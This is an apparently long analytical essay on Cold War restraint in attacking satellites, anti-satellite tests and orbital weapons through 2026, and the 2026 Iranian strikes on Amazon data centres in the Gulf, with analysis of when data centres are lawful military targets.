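
In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, although the two countries were at peace. It never shot down a photographic satellite, even after its interceptor entered service in the early 1970s. Peace alone had not protected the plane, so something else probably helped protect the satellites. One difference was that a country legally controls its airspace but not the orbits above it. Another was that Soviet satellites were by then flying over the United States.

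However, satellites that did not help verify treaties also survived. In April 1976 Scowcroft told Ford that the Soviet interceptor could also disable two other kinds of American satellite in low orbit, the Navy's ocean-surveillance satellites and the navigation satellites its submarines used. The non-interference clauses did not cover either kind. The navigation satellites helped submarines that carried nuclear missiles, so fear of a nuclear war might have protected them. That fear is a less obvious reason to spare the ocean-surveillance satellites, which the Soviet navy had good reason to dislike. If satellites without any special status were also safe in peacetime, special status cannot fully explain why the others were left alone.

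The United States also learned much more from its satellites than the Soviet Union did from its own. Moscow may have tolerated American satellites partly because Washington would not have signed the 1972 treaties without them. This inference from Soviet behavior would explain why a closed society accepted observation, but not why it continued to do so in the early 1980s, when it was getting few new agreements in return.

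### The threat of retaliation

In 1972 Amrom Katz, who had worked on the first American reconnaissance satellites, argued in a memorandum that the Soviet Union would not use its interceptor because the consequences would be too grave. Bateman (2020), in *America Can Protect Its Satellites Without Kinetic Space Weapons*, cites the memorandum as evidence that not everyone in Washington thought the United States needed a similar weapon.

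Katz's argument leaves open what the consequences would be. Koplow, in *Deterrence as the MacGuffin*, a law review article on space arms control, distinguishes retaliation in kind from retaliation by other means or in another place. A country that lost a satellite could destroy one of the attacker's satellites, bomb its launch site or attack its ships. Koplow argues that deterrence works less well in space today because the United States depends on satellites more than its rivals do. It would therefore be hurt more if each side destroyed the other's satellites. This was also true during the Cold War.

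The United States and the Soviet Union had interceptors in service at different times, which allows a rough test of whether the threat of retaliation in kind explains their restraint. From 1963 until the early 1970s only the United States had one. From about 1975 only the Soviet Union did, because the American air-launched missile never became operational. If the threat had been essential, each side should have been tempted to attack when the other had no such weapon, but neither is known to have done so. The American period is a weak test, since using a nuclear interceptor would have harmed American satellites. The Soviet period is a better one, because for more than a decade Moscow had a non-nuclear weapon and Washington could not reply in kind.

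American officials drew different conclusions from this imbalance. Scowcroft told Ford in April 1976 that an American interceptor would not help satellites survive, and that the United States had other ways to deter a Soviet attack. The White House panel shared his doubts, but Reagan later wanted the weapon partly as a deterrent.

The risk of retaliation against targets on the ground is a more plausible reason for Soviet caution. In 1983 the CIA wrote that even in a war with NATO, a Soviet decision to launch interceptors early would depend on how the United States might respond, including the chance that it would attack Soviet launch sites. The Soviet Union depended heavily on frequent launches, so this was a good reason for restraint, but the evidence for it is American analysts' estimate of what Soviet leaders would fear.

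### Damage to the attacker's own satellites

In *The Politics of Space Security*, the political scientist James Clay Moltz attributes this restraint mainly to the physical environment of space. He argues that the two governments gradually learned how easily radiation and debris could ruin the orbits they both needed. By his account, a dozen nuclear explosions could have made the region near Earth useless for most purposes indefinitely. Each side therefore accepted limits on its weapons in return for safe access to space. He does not think this outcome was inevitable, since misunderstandings or attempts to gain an advantage could have led to a much more dangerous competition.

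There is strong evidence that radiation discouraged attacks on satellites. The damage from Starfish Prime and the National Reconnaissance Office's later warning made the American nuclear interceptor hard to use. It would have been hard to use even if the Soviet Union had shown no restraint, so this is evidence of self-protection more than of a tacit bargain.

*The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* asks whether limiting a weapon to protect one's own satellites counts as arms control or is simply a way to make one's forces as effective as possible, and whether there is any difference. There was no difference for the survival of the satellites. But self-protection gives a government no reason to spare a rival's satellites if a weapon that doesn't endanger its own becomes available.

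Concern about debris is a much weaker explanation for restraint during the Cold War, since it did not prevent the early Soviet tests or the destruction of Solwind in 1985. Moltz writes that the Solwind test taught American officials more about the risk and led them to change military practices. If they learned this in 1985, that knowledge cannot explain why both sides had left each other's satellites alone for the previous two decades. Soviet testers reportedly showed some concern earlier, but the Soviet Union continued to prepare the weapon for use.

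### Reach, money and politics

The limited reach of interceptors explains why American early-warning satellites were safe from the Soviet interceptor, and almost fully explains why Soviet ones were safe from the American missile. It does not explain the restraint in using lasers and jamming, or the survival of photographic satellites. The limit was also partly a choice. Scowcroft's memorandum of December 1976 shows that the United States was already looking for ways to keep interceptors out of high orbits before it had a weapon that could threaten satellites there.

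Budget limits restrained the American program more than the Soviet one. Smith warned in 1976 that budget pressures would continue to hold back an American weapon unless the president made a clear decision. In the 1980s, rising costs and Congress did much to end the air-launched missile program. The Soviet Union spent more freely. The CIA estimated that the total cost of the Soviet space program rose from $10 billion in 1978 to $20 billion in 1983, more than 1.5 percent of the country's national product.

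A shortage of money can explain why a country builds few weapons, but not why it does not use one it already has. The Soviet interceptor was in service, with rockets and launchpads available. Launching it at an American satellite would have cost little more than launching it at a Soviet target, which the Soviet Union had done 20 times.

### How a limit can hold without an agreement

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how enemies can keep to a limit they have never agreed on. Two enemies may share an interest in keeping a war from growing even as each tries to win it. If they cannot negotiate, each must guess where the other will stop. They are most likely to settle on a line that stands out to both, such as a river between two armies. The river may have no other merit, but each commander can expect the other to notice it.

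Of Schelling's examples, the restraint over poison gas in the Second World War most closely resembles the restraint over satellites. In passages that appear in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he notes that a 1925 treaty had outlawed gas, but he does not think this explains why nobody used it. The treaty gave both sides a rule they could choose to follow, and the threat of retaliation with gas enforced it. "No gas" was, in his words, "simple and unambiguous", while a rule allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

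The line between physically damaging a satellite and leaving it intact was fairly clear. Both sides could track satellites in low orbit and would usually have noticed if one broke up. The line was less clear for lesser kinds of interference, because a government could not always tell jamming or a laser from a fault, and the two delegations in 1979 could not agree on which acts to prohibit. The historical record fits this distinction. Neither side is known to have destroyed the other's satellites, but there are credible reports that American lasers illuminated Soviet satellites, and the Heritage Foundation accused Moscow of electronically interfering with American ones.

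A tacit limit also depends on both sides expecting it to last. Suppose that destroying a rival's satellites would bring a one-time gain of G but end a mutual restraint worth V a month to the attacker. If the restraint would otherwise have had a probability p of lasting from each month into the next, the attacker gives up an expected total of V × p/(1 − p), and is better off holding back if this is more than G. The loss equals 19 months' worth of restraint when p is 0.95, but only one month's worth when p is 0.5. In a stable peace, p is high and G is low. As war approaches, p falls because the restraint may soon end anyway, and G rises because blinding the enemy becomes more useful.

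The Soviet Union probably benefited less than the United States from both sides keeping their satellites. The CIA thought Soviet leaders might see an advantage in heavy satellite losses on both sides during a war. If they did, the prospect of losing satellites in return would not have restrained them, and a tacit limit on attacking satellites would have had to rest on something else, such as the fear of nuclear war or of strikes on the ground. Gas warfare was different because neither side could expect to gain from an exchange of gas attacks.

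The two sides also signaled poorly, each holding back for a time without telling the other what it expected in return. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities* notes that other countries can misread American attempts at tacit bargaining in space. American officials had the same difficulty with the Soviet Union in 1979, when they could see that it had stopped testing but did not know why. Carter kept his own possible limit on tests private.

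### Would restraint have survived the start of a war?

American analysts gave their most detailed answer in December 1985. The table summarizes how likely they thought Soviet interference with American satellites would be. "Reversible" covers jamming, temporary blinding and false signals. The CIA's 1983 estimate had defined the likelihood terms as percentages, with "very low" meaning less than 10 percent, "low" 10 to 40, "moderate" 40 to 60, "high" 60 to 90 and "very high" more than 90.

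| Situation | Reversible interference | Physical destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime or purely political tension | Very low | Very low |
| One superpower fighting in a local war outside Europe | Very low, or low if American satellites threatened Soviet interests | Very low |
| Both supporting opposite sides in a local war outside Europe | Low to moderate | Low |
| Major crisis in Europe, with war possible | Low to moderate | Very low to low |
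| Large-scale fighting between them outside Europe | High | Low to moderate |
| Conventional war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact | High | Low at the beginning, high over the course of the war |
| Nuclear war apparently imminent | Very high | Very high |

If these figures were right, restraint on physical attacks might well have lasted through the first days of a war in Europe. The analysts thought that Soviet leaders would at first be unsure how the United States would respond, and that attacks would become more likely as nuclear use drew closer. Photographic satellites would have been in danger during the conventional fighting, but early-warning satellites would probably have been spared until nuclear war seemed imminent. Jamming could have begun much earlier than physical attacks.

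The estimates also imply that Moscow would not have attacked a satellite merely as a warning, since the analysts expected it to act for military advantage. According to the CIA's 1983 estimate, Soviet officers saw space as an extension of the battlefields below and thought satellites would be attacked in a war, just as the forces they supported would be.

American plans were similar. The White House panel of 1976 wanted an interceptor for use in "crisis situations or in war", able to reach a newly launched satellite within about a day so that the Soviet Union could not quickly replace its losses. The United States intended to keep its promise not to interfere with photographic satellites in peacetime, but they were among the interceptor's possible targets in a war.

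Ford's policy for protecting American satellites drew the same distinction. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 333*, he relied on treaties and political measures to protect them in peacetime and crises. He also ordered technical improvements to extend their survival into "higher level conflict scenarios". The improvements were meant to warn of an attack, confirm that it had happened and leave time to choose a response. He evidently did not expect treaties to be enough in a major war.

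The forecasts of Soviet behavior warrant some caution. In *Review Essay 124*, a review of Bateman's book on space weapons, the historian Savranskaya (2025) argues that most American intelligence estimates in the early 1980s exaggerated Soviet strategic capabilities. Analysts who overestimated Soviet weapons may also have overestimated how readily the Soviets would use them. The forecasts were also not based on a known Soviet war plan. But Soviet behavior in the 1982 exercise supports the forecasts.

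### The sceptics' case

A sceptic would say that the two countries were no more restrained than an army that does not fire its artillery in peacetime. They built weapons to destroy satellites in a war, and they did not use them because there was no war.

Much in American policy supports this view. Dickey (2020), writing for the Aerospace Corporation, a research organization that works for the US government, finds that the highest levels of government have consistently rejected treating space as a sanctuary since 1976. Some earlier administrations had favored a sanctuary while also developing anti-satellite weapons. Lambakis (2021), who studies space policy at the National Institute for Public Policy, writes that the United States began to see space as an active domain of war in the 1970s and that Reagan took the idea further. Smith dismissed the sanctuary option in 1976 because nobody could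 enforce or verify it. Bateman thinks the safety of intelligence satellites was essential to nuclear stability, but he agrees that space had not been a true sanctuary since the 1960s.

The sceptics can also point out that satellites with no special protection survived, and that the Soviet evidence is weak. No Soviet leader is known to have ordered that American satellites be spared in return for the safety of Soviet ones, and Gorbachev's refusal in 1987 concerned tests.

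But the sceptics' explanation is incomplete. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in peacetime, so the absence of war did not by itself make satellites safe. Peace also lasted partly because leaders on both sides avoided many actions that might have started a war, as destroying a satellite might have. Buchheim, the American negotiator, told the Soviets at Vienna in 1979 that he expected mutual restraint, but only until one side had serious reasons to attack.

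The evidence therefore supports modest tacit restraint in peacetime and crises. There is weaker evidence for a shared rule that would have protected reconnaissance satellites in a war. There is better reason to expect that early-warning satellites would have been spared during conventional fighting, but this expectation is based mainly on the limits of the weapons and on American forecasts of Soviet behavior.

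### The conditions that kept the satellites safe

This ranking reflects the strength of the evidence that each condition helped to prevent attacks, which is not necessarily the same as its importance.

1. The two countries never fought each other directly. Both prepared to attack satellites in a war, American analysts expected the danger to rise sharply once one began, and even satellites without treaty protection were safe in peacetime. The U-2 shows that peace was not enough on its own.
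2. Interceptors could not effectively reach early-warning satellites. The evidence is physical and very strong, but it does not apply to lasers, jamming or satellites in low orbit.
3. Nuclear explosions in space would have damaged the attacker's own satellites. American documents confirm that this made the nuclear interceptor hard to use. It gave neither side a reason to avoid non-nuclear weapons.
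4. Both countries came to accept observation from orbit and to depend on it for arms control. The Soviet change of position in 1963, the promises of 1972 and the contrast with spy planes all support this for reconnaissance satellites in peacetime.
5. Leaders feared that an attack would lead to nuclear war or to retaliation on the ground. The American decision of 1966 is direct evidence, but the case for Soviet fears depends mostly on what Americans thought Moscow would do.
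6. Costs and domestic politics limited the American arsenal. They made an American attack less practical from the mid-1970s, but they do not explain why the Soviet Union left its working interceptor unused.
7. The threat of losing satellites in return and the fear of debris have the least support. The Soviet Union held back for years when the United States had no interceptor, and both countries carried out tests that left debris in orbit.

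## What remained of restraint in orbit by 2026

No country is publicly known to have destroyed a satellite in the 15 years after the Soviet Union broke up. China ended that pause by destroying one in January 2007, and three other countries later did the same.

| Date | Country | Target | Height (km) | Debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | China | Fengyun-1C, an old weather satellite | About 865 | More than 3,000 tracked pieces, many of which will stay up for decades |
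| February 2008 | United States | USA-193, a reconnaissance satellite that failed soon after launch | About 250 | Fewer than 200 pieces, all down by the end of 2009 |
| March 2019 | India | Microsat-R, launched two months earlier | About 280 | More than 100 pieces, all down within about three years |
| November 2021 | Russia | Kosmos 1408, a dead Soviet satellite | About 480 | More than 1,500 tracked pieces |

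Each country hit its own satellite with a direct-ascent missile. The United States said its purpose was to protect people on the ground from the satellite's toxic fuel, not to test a weapon. Even so, the strike showed that a missile-defense interceptor fired from a ship could destroy a satellite in low orbit.

Fear of debris did not stop these countries, though it may have influenced the heights at which the United States and India chose to strike. The Russian test endangered the International Space Station, which had Russian cosmonauts on board. According to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, published in April, American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests have created 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, and 2,773 of them, or 40 percent, are still in orbit.

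### The American pledge of 2022

In April 2022, five months after the Russian test, the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. That December China and Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution that called on all countries to do the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026).

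The pledge apparently still stood in September 2026, when Marcia Smith (2026), in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*, listed it among the few limits on American weapons in space. It is not a law, so a president could drop it without a vote, which makes it easier to abandon than the congressional moratorium of 1985 was. The pledge also leaves the United States free to put weapons in orbit and test them there.

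Smith described Russia's 2021 test as the most recent to destroy a satellite. The pause in such tests has therefore lasted five years, although of the three main powers only the United States promised to observe it. China and Russia may be holding back to avoid debris or criticism. They may also have little need for another test, since both have shown that their missiles work. The Soviet Union was in a similar position when it paused its tests after 1971.

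### The end of the non-interference promise

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry ended the two countries' promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means, a promise they had made in successive treaties since 1972. They also lost the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where either side could raise a complaint in private.

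By the time the promise ended, satellites had become more important for monitoring nuclear forces, because inspectors had stopped visiting missile bases during the COVID-19 pandemic and never returned.

*Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, warns that if something blinded an early-warning satellite now, analysts could suspect an attack was under way. They could have suspected the same under the treaty, as many in the Pentagon did in 1975. But deliberate interference with monitoring satellites clearly violated the treaty, so a government that wanted to keep the treaty had a reason not to interfere. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents has no end date, but it does not forbid such interference.

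New START's non-interference promise never bound China or protected commercial satellites. *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control*, a *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted in *Al Majalla*, proposed a global treaty that would do both. The treaty would apply only in peacetime because, the article conceded, satellites might be "too tempting to resist" as targets in a war. The article appeared before the United States and Russia extended New START in 2021, and there is still no such treaty. CFR recommends that Washington seek a new non-interference promise from Moscow in any further nuclear talks.

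### American weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" to defend its forces. No American official had said this publicly before. When an interviewer asked for details minutes later, Meink replied that he had chosen the phrase carefully and would not add to it. The government has not confirmed how many of these weapons there are, where they orbit or what they do.

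Victoria Samson, who works on space security at the Secure World Foundation, suggested on X that they might be jammers. She told Smith that Russia and China already had jammers in space and that she assumed the United States did too. If she is right, the announcement mostly acknowledged a capability the United States already had. She also worried that China and Russia would use the announcement to justify their own weapons, in a contest where the United States has the most to lose.

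A day after Meink spoke, General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said the weapons could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association infers that the United States might use the weapons against satellites that help an enemy fight on the ground, not only to protect its own satellites. President Ford gave much the same reason in 1977 for building an interceptor.

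On 16 September CNN reported that Russia had given Iran satellite intelligence before an Iranian missile strike on an American base in Saudi Arabia on 27 March. The strike wounded 12 service members and destroyed a radar aircraft. CNN cited unnamed American officials and foreign intelligence sources, so Russia's role is less certain than the strike itself.

### The Chinese interceptor

The Pentagon has confirmed only that it is "aware of China's recent space weapon test". An official gave this statement to Trevithick and Altman (2026, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*) on 1 December, after Reuters reported the test. President Trump told reporters the same day that the United States was looking into it and added, "We test weapons in space," without saying which weapons he meant.

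Three anonymous sources told Reuters that in late October the Chinese satellite Shiyan-33 had fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit. Two anonymous sources had said earlier that the test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft. The Chinese defense ministry did not respond, and state media had described the satellite's purpose as scientific.

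Some independent evidence fits this account without proving it. Trevithick (2026) notes in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* that the satellite's path lined up with a reported missile test from Taiyuan, in northern China, on 31 October. Radar data show that the satellite made small altitude changes around the time of the test. Photographs by the American company Vantor show steerable thrusters and what may be a mounting ring for a payload, but no obvious launcher.

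The Soviet Union had already fired a cannon from a space station in 1975, and the United States accused Russia of launching a projectile from a satellite in 2020. A satellite is a much easier target than a missile in flight because an attacker can calculate the satellite's path days ahead. Two of Reuters' sources said American officials therefore see the Chinese system as a threat to satellites as well.

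Samson pointed out that a worldwide missile defense would need thousands of orbiting interceptors, because the Earth turns beneath them and most would be in the wrong place at any moment. An attacker targeting a satellite can wait until an interceptor comes close enough, so a few interceptors could threaten important satellites long before China could build a useful missile defense.

The United States is developing interceptors of its own for Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense system. The Space Force hopes to first test them in 2028, and there is no public record of an earlier test in orbit. China launched Shiyan-33 in March, almost six months before Meink's announcement, so the announcement cannot explain why China built the satellite. The announcement might have affected the timing of the Chinese test, but no evidence of that has emerged.

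### The reported Russian nuclear weapon

On 23 November 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Russia might soon put a nuclear warhead into orbit. According to their account, summarized in Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026), a satellite called Sputnik-S had stood ready near Moscow for several years. In early November intelligence agencies had warned that Russia could launch it within 60 days, or by early January 2027. Russia was not known to have launched it by the beginning of December.

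Germany's foreign intelligence service and its military's Space Command would neither confirm nor deny this, while a government spokesman said Berlin took the reports "very seriously" (Cook, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, 2026). NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, answered a question about the reports with a general promise to keep the alliance safe, including in space (Reuters, *Asked about Russian satellite reports, NATO says it constantly assesses situation*, 2026). The Russian embassy in Berlin called the allegations unfounded.

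Other officials had spoken publicly about the program, but more cautiously. Major General Michael Traut, head of the German Space Command, said in June that there was a "suspicion" that Russia might be working on the technology. The US Defense Intelligence Agency assessed in October that Russia was developing a satellite able to carry a nuclear weapon. The anonymous German sources went further, saying that a finished weapon existed and could be launched within weeks. In Meduza's account, they described what Russia could do, whereas Cook wrote that Russia was "planning" a launch.

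The United States made the accusation in 2024. That April, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the Outer Space Treaty, which prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit, and China abstained. The United States also believes that Kosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched shortly before invading Ukraine in February 2022, is connected to the program. Russia said the satellite was for testing how equipment withstands radiation.

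A launch would break the main legal limit on space weapons that both superpowers had observed since 1967. It would not mean Russia intended to explode the device. Experts estimate that an explosion would disable about a third of the satellites in low Earth orbit within hours or days, and others later. William Alberque, a former NATO official, told Cook that an explosion would probably destroy Russia's own satellites and China's. The same problem made the American nuclear interceptor hard to use after Starfish Prime.

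Western forces depend more on satellites than Russian forces do, so Moscow might expect to lose less from an explosion in orbit. It might also see value in a weapon it never used, since the threat alone could make other governments more cautious.

### How the targets have changed

During the Cold War, the satellites most directly tied to weapons were the Soviet ones that tracked ships. Armies now routinely use satellites to find targets, guide weapons and communicate with units in the field. This gives an enemy a strong reason to attack satellites in a conventional war, and treating one or two special types as off limits would do less to prevent such attacks.

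Private companies also own many of these satellites. *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, asks whether countries may increasingly regard commercial satellites as legitimate military targets. One company's network may serve both an army and millions of civilians in several countries, so it is unclear whom an attack would hurt or which government would respond.

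The size of the new commercial fleets gives them some protection. Destroying a few satellites out of thousands would achieve little, unlike an attack on the handful of American photographic satellites in the 1970s. An interceptor might also cost more than its target. Attacks on single satellites are therefore less attractive, but jamming, cyberattacks and nuclear explosions are more attractive because they can affect many satellites at once.

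Early-warning satellites have also become useful in conventional war. American ones detected Iraqi missiles with conventional warheads in the 1991 Gulf War, and such satellites now help missile defenses find their targets. A country firing conventional missiles could therefore want to blind the satellites just to get its missiles through, and their owner might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. During the Cold War, each side could more easily assume that nobody would attack these satellites except to begin a nuclear war.

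Satellites in high orbits have lost much of the protection that distance gave them. In 2022 a Chinese satellite took hold of a dead navigation satellite near geostationary orbit and towed it away. China presented this as a civilian mission, and an American company's spacecraft had docked with another satellite in 2020. But a spacecraft that can move a cooperative or dead satellite might also be able to damage a working one. CSIS reports that Chinese satellites have since practised increasingly sophisticated close approaches in these orbits.

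### Attacks in recent wars

There is still no public record of any country destroying another's satellite. The Secure World Foundation found that countries were using only non-destructive methods against space systems in active wars. Its information ended on 28 February 2026, and none of the accounts of later events that year describes an attack that destroyed a satellite.

There has been much less restraint in jamming. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) quotes Samson as saying that jamming is increasing both in wars and outside them. Most GPS jamming overwhelms receivers on the ground and leaves the satellites unharmed, so it is milder than attacking a spacecraft. In Iran, jamming has increased greatly, and there has also been spoofing of Starlink, SpaceX's commercial satellite network.

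These wars test restraint better than the Cold War's long peace did, because satellites have helped kill soldiers. Three months before it invaded Ukraine, Russia showed that it could destroy a satellite, and it has since fought an army that relies on Western satellites. If CNN's report is right, the United States had a similar grievance against Russian satellites in 2026. Neither country is known to have destroyed any of the satellites involved.

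This is close to what American analysts predicted in 1985 for a local war in which the superpowers backed opposite sides. They saw much greater danger in a direct war between the two. The United States has not fought such a war against Russia or China, so the remaining restraint has not yet been tested under the conditions most likely to break it.

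## The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf

No country is known to have destroyed a satellite in the wars of 2026, but both sides in the Iran war reportedly bombed data centres, which house the computers behind services from banking apps to AI. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated against neighbouring countries as well as American bases. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones, which explode on impact, struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power and storage. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, called this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

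Amazon at first blamed "objects" for the fire. On 2 March it confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that Iran's Fars News Agency claimed the Bahrain facility was a deliberate target. The lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, writing in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, could not tell whether the drone had narrowly missed the Bahrain facility or had been aimed at something else.

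In response, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, *In the Line of Fire*, 2026). SMEX cites civil society reports that one of them was linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which claimed the strikes on Amazon. There is less public evidence about these attacks than about those in the Gulf.

### From outages to permanent loss

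The UAE strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that are meant to keep working if one zone fails. The drones impaired two of the UAE region's three zones at once, which was more than the usual backup arrangements could handle (Abuwasel, 2026, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*). Amazon confirmed that the attacks disrupted about 60 of its services in the region (The Record, *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*). Customers had trouble with banking, payment and delivery apps.

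Drone activity disrupted the region again in late March, and Amazon did not immediately say whether a drone had hit its facility in Bahrain. On 1 April an Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations there, according to a Financial Times source cited in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed an Iranian attack and a fire at a company's facility but did not name the company. MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain* placed the attack at a telephone company's site in Hamala that also housed AWS equipment.

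On 30 April Amazon said that neither its Bahrain nor its UAE cloud region could properly support customers' applications and that repairs would take several months, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*. Some work in the UAE region continued normally.

Fighting resumed in July after a truce. On 21 July the Revolutionary Guards said they had fired cruise missiles at Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain and destroyed it. At first there was no independent evidence for the claim (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Amazon's public status page could not show whether it was true, because the region had already been offline for months.

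A week later, Iran's Tasnim news agency published detailed satellite images that showed heavy damage to two Amazon data centres, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar. Bloomberg checked images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, which also showed damage at both sites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The European images were too coarse to show how severe the damage was, so they support Iran's claim to have hit the sites but not its claim to have destroyed them. Amazon declined to comment.

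On 15 September Amazon announced that it had permanently lost any customer data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers in both regions had already moved, often by using backups kept elsewhere. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

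Amazon did not say how much of the loss in Bahrain came from the July missiles. The earlier attacks alone might have caused it, since the UAE zone was also beyond recovery and is not known to have been hit in July.

### Military target or economic pressure

Iran's explanations for the strikes changed. In March, Iranian media said the purpose of the attack was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. At the end of the month, the Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies they linked to the assassination of Iranian officials. The Guards described the July strike as retaliation for an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. According to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article reprinted by Egypt Independent, Iran also said it had struck again because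 Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence.

Amazon is one of four companies that share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. News organizations also reported that American forces had used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. Claude runs on AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

But AWS has data centres around the world, and no public evidence shows that the American military used the ones Iran hit. The Pentagon requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises unless an official authorizes an exception. Klonowska and Schmitt thought that if the military used the Gulf sites, it was more likely to run AI there than to store data, because nearby computers respond faster. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) goes beyond this evidence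 in stating that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for the war.

RUSI considered it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the data centres. Its analysts suggested that Iran attacked them to make the region look unsafe for investment, since Gulf governments had spent heavily to attract technology companies. They also suggested that losing access to banks and payments would make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. CNN described the strikes, along with attacks on refineries and tourist attractions, as part of an Iranian strategy of inflicting economic damage in response to military strength.

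The July strike fits the economic explanation better than the military one. The Bahrain region had been offline for months, so the missiles could hardly have interrupted much military computing, although they might have prevented repairs. Iran called the strike retaliation for Darkhovin, which also suggests that it chose the target partly to punish the United States. The motives in March are harder to separate, because an Iranian commander could have hoped for both military and economic effects without knowing what was on the servers.

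### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict treats every object as either civilian, and therefore protected from attack, or a "military objective". The definition comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to it, but the definition binds them as customary law. An object must meet two conditions at the time of the attack:

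1. Its nature, location, use or intended use makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage.

A data centre that processes military intelligence or runs AI for planning operations would clearly meet the first condition. A contract between a data centre's owner and the Pentagon would not be enough, because the centre itself must serve the military or be about to do so.

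Past military use is not enough to make a data centre a target either. The Intercept (2026) described an Amazon data centre in Indiana whose 500,000 chips helped to build Claude. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said that such a site could become a target if it was currently training a model for use in military operations. If the training had ended and the site had no other military role, it would keep its protection.

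Under the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether an object is civilian must presume that it is. This is a problem for Iran's first explanation, because Iran had to establish the data centres' role before attacking them and could not attack them to find out. The economic explanation would not help Iran legally either. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that economic or psychological gains do not count as a military advantage.

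The harder cases are "dual-use" data centres, which serve civilians and armed forces at once. Civilian use does not protect a building that meets both conditions. But the attacker must still take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers and governments disagree about several points that affect this judgment:

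| Question | One position | The other position |
|---|---|---|
| If the military uses part of a building, is all of it a target? | Yes (majority view) | Only the military part, if the attacker can identify it and hit it separately |
| Do civilian servers inside such a building count as civilian harm? | No, if the attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest (United States and Israel) | Yes (International Committee of the Red Cross) |
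| Does the loss of civilian data count as damage to an object? | No, only physical damage counts | Yes |
| Can something be a target because its revenue helps to pay for the war? | Yes (United States) | No (most states and commentators) |

The American positions would partly help Iran. If the American military had used the UAE sites in a way that met both conditions, Iran would not, in the US view, have had to weigh the damage to civilian servers in the same buildings. Iran could also try to use the American argument about revenue, but that argument usually concerns oil exports, which are much more closely connected to a war than a cloud company's income is.

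Just Security reports a consensus that mere inconvenience from an outage, such as trouble reaching a bank account, does not count as civilian harm. An outage that cut off medical care and injured patients would count if the attacker could have foreseen the injuries. The data that Amazon could not restore may count, depending on the unresolved question of whether data is an object. If the military can switch to a backup elsewhere, destroying one data centre gives the attacker less advantage and so justifies less civilian harm.

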